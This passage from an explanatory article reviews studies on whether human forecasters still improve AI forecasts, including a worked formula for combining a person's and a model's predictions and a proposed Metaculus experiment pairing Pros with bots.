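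People who agree about the ceiling can disagree about what it means for AI in general. Narayanan and Kapoor think people are near the limit in many other tasks too. Reeves expects AI to become far better than people at most things, but not at forecasting. He compares forecasting to Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill, so a superintelligent player would have no advantage.

### Whether people still improve AI forecasts

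The human standard can also rise, because people forecast with AI too. If bots trail the Pros by five points and gain 0.9 points a month, they would catch up in about six months if the Pros stay at the same level. If AI tools help the Pros improve half as fast as the bots, it would take about eleven months. Metaculus notes that the human lines on its leaderboard may move, because they are running averages that include new questions.

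A few model generations ago, ordinary forecasters did better with a more advanced AI assistant. *AI-augmented predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment with 991 people. Some could consult an assistant built on GPT-4 Turbo and designed to give good forecasting advice. Others had one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates. Both groups were 24% to 28% more accurate than a control group, whose less advanced model gave no numerical predictions and didn't explicitly discuss the forecasts.

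Surprisingly, the bad assistant helped too. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* notes that the experiment didn't isolate the reason. People may have benefited from discussing their forecasts, or from information the assistant supplied even when its probabilities were poor. The experiment only compared people who had different AI assistants. With today's systems, it matters more whether a person and an AI system together beat the AI system alone.

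In 2025, human judgment still improved AI forecasts a lot. Combining the forecasts of Alur and colleagues' AIA Forecaster with the market price improved the Brier score from 0.126 to 0.106. The price came from many traders, some of whom may have used bots, so this doesn't show that one person could have improved the forecasts as much.

A later study, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), found no such benefit when people and models predicted how well new ventures would do. Combining the best person's predictions with those of the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a correlation of 0.67 with the results, no better than the model alone. No other pairing of a person and a model showed a benefit either. The only pair that did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone was Gemini 2.5 Pro and another model, GPT-5 Mini.

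The two results can both be right, because the value of a second forecaster depends on how similar its mistakes are as well as on how accurate it is. If the AI system's typical error is a, the person's is h, and the correlation between their errors is r, giving the person some weight helps whenever

r < a/h

Suppose the person's errors are 1.5 times as large as the AI system's, and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. Adding the person's forecasts can still improve on the AI system's alone, because 0.5 is less than 1/1.5, or 0.67. But the weights matter. A plain average has a squared error 19% larger than the AI system's, while an average that gives the person a weight of 14% has one 4% smaller. Someone who tried only the plain average would wrongly conclude that the person had nothing to add.

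The venture study also combined only finished predictions, so it couldn't show what happens when a person questions the AI system and corrects its mistakes. A small pilot on Polymarket questions suggests that few people do this well. Most participants either adopted the model's forecast or used the model to confirm their own first guess, and those who sought confirmation did worse than the model alone. A minority reasoned with the model, and their forecasts were about as accurate as the market's or better. They stood out for traits such as curiosity and intellectual humility, not for cognitive ability.

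None of these studies tested Pros or superforecasters working with the best systems of 2026. Good Judgment favors combining superforecasters with AI, but it hasn't published scores for that combination. Its head, Hatch, has invited the leading AI companies to a contest in which people and AI systems would answer the same questions at the same time, and said in July that none had responded.

Metaculus could test the combination of Pros and bots within its existing matches. On a random half of the questions, it could show the Pros the best bot's forecast and reasoning before they answered. If the Pros beat the bot by more on those questions than on the others, seeing its work would have helped them. Metaculus would also need to compare the Pros' forecasts on those questions with the bot's own to see whether the Pros improved on the bot. They might not, even if the two sides tied in ordinary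 matches, if they adopted the bot's good forecasts and overruled it in the wrong places.
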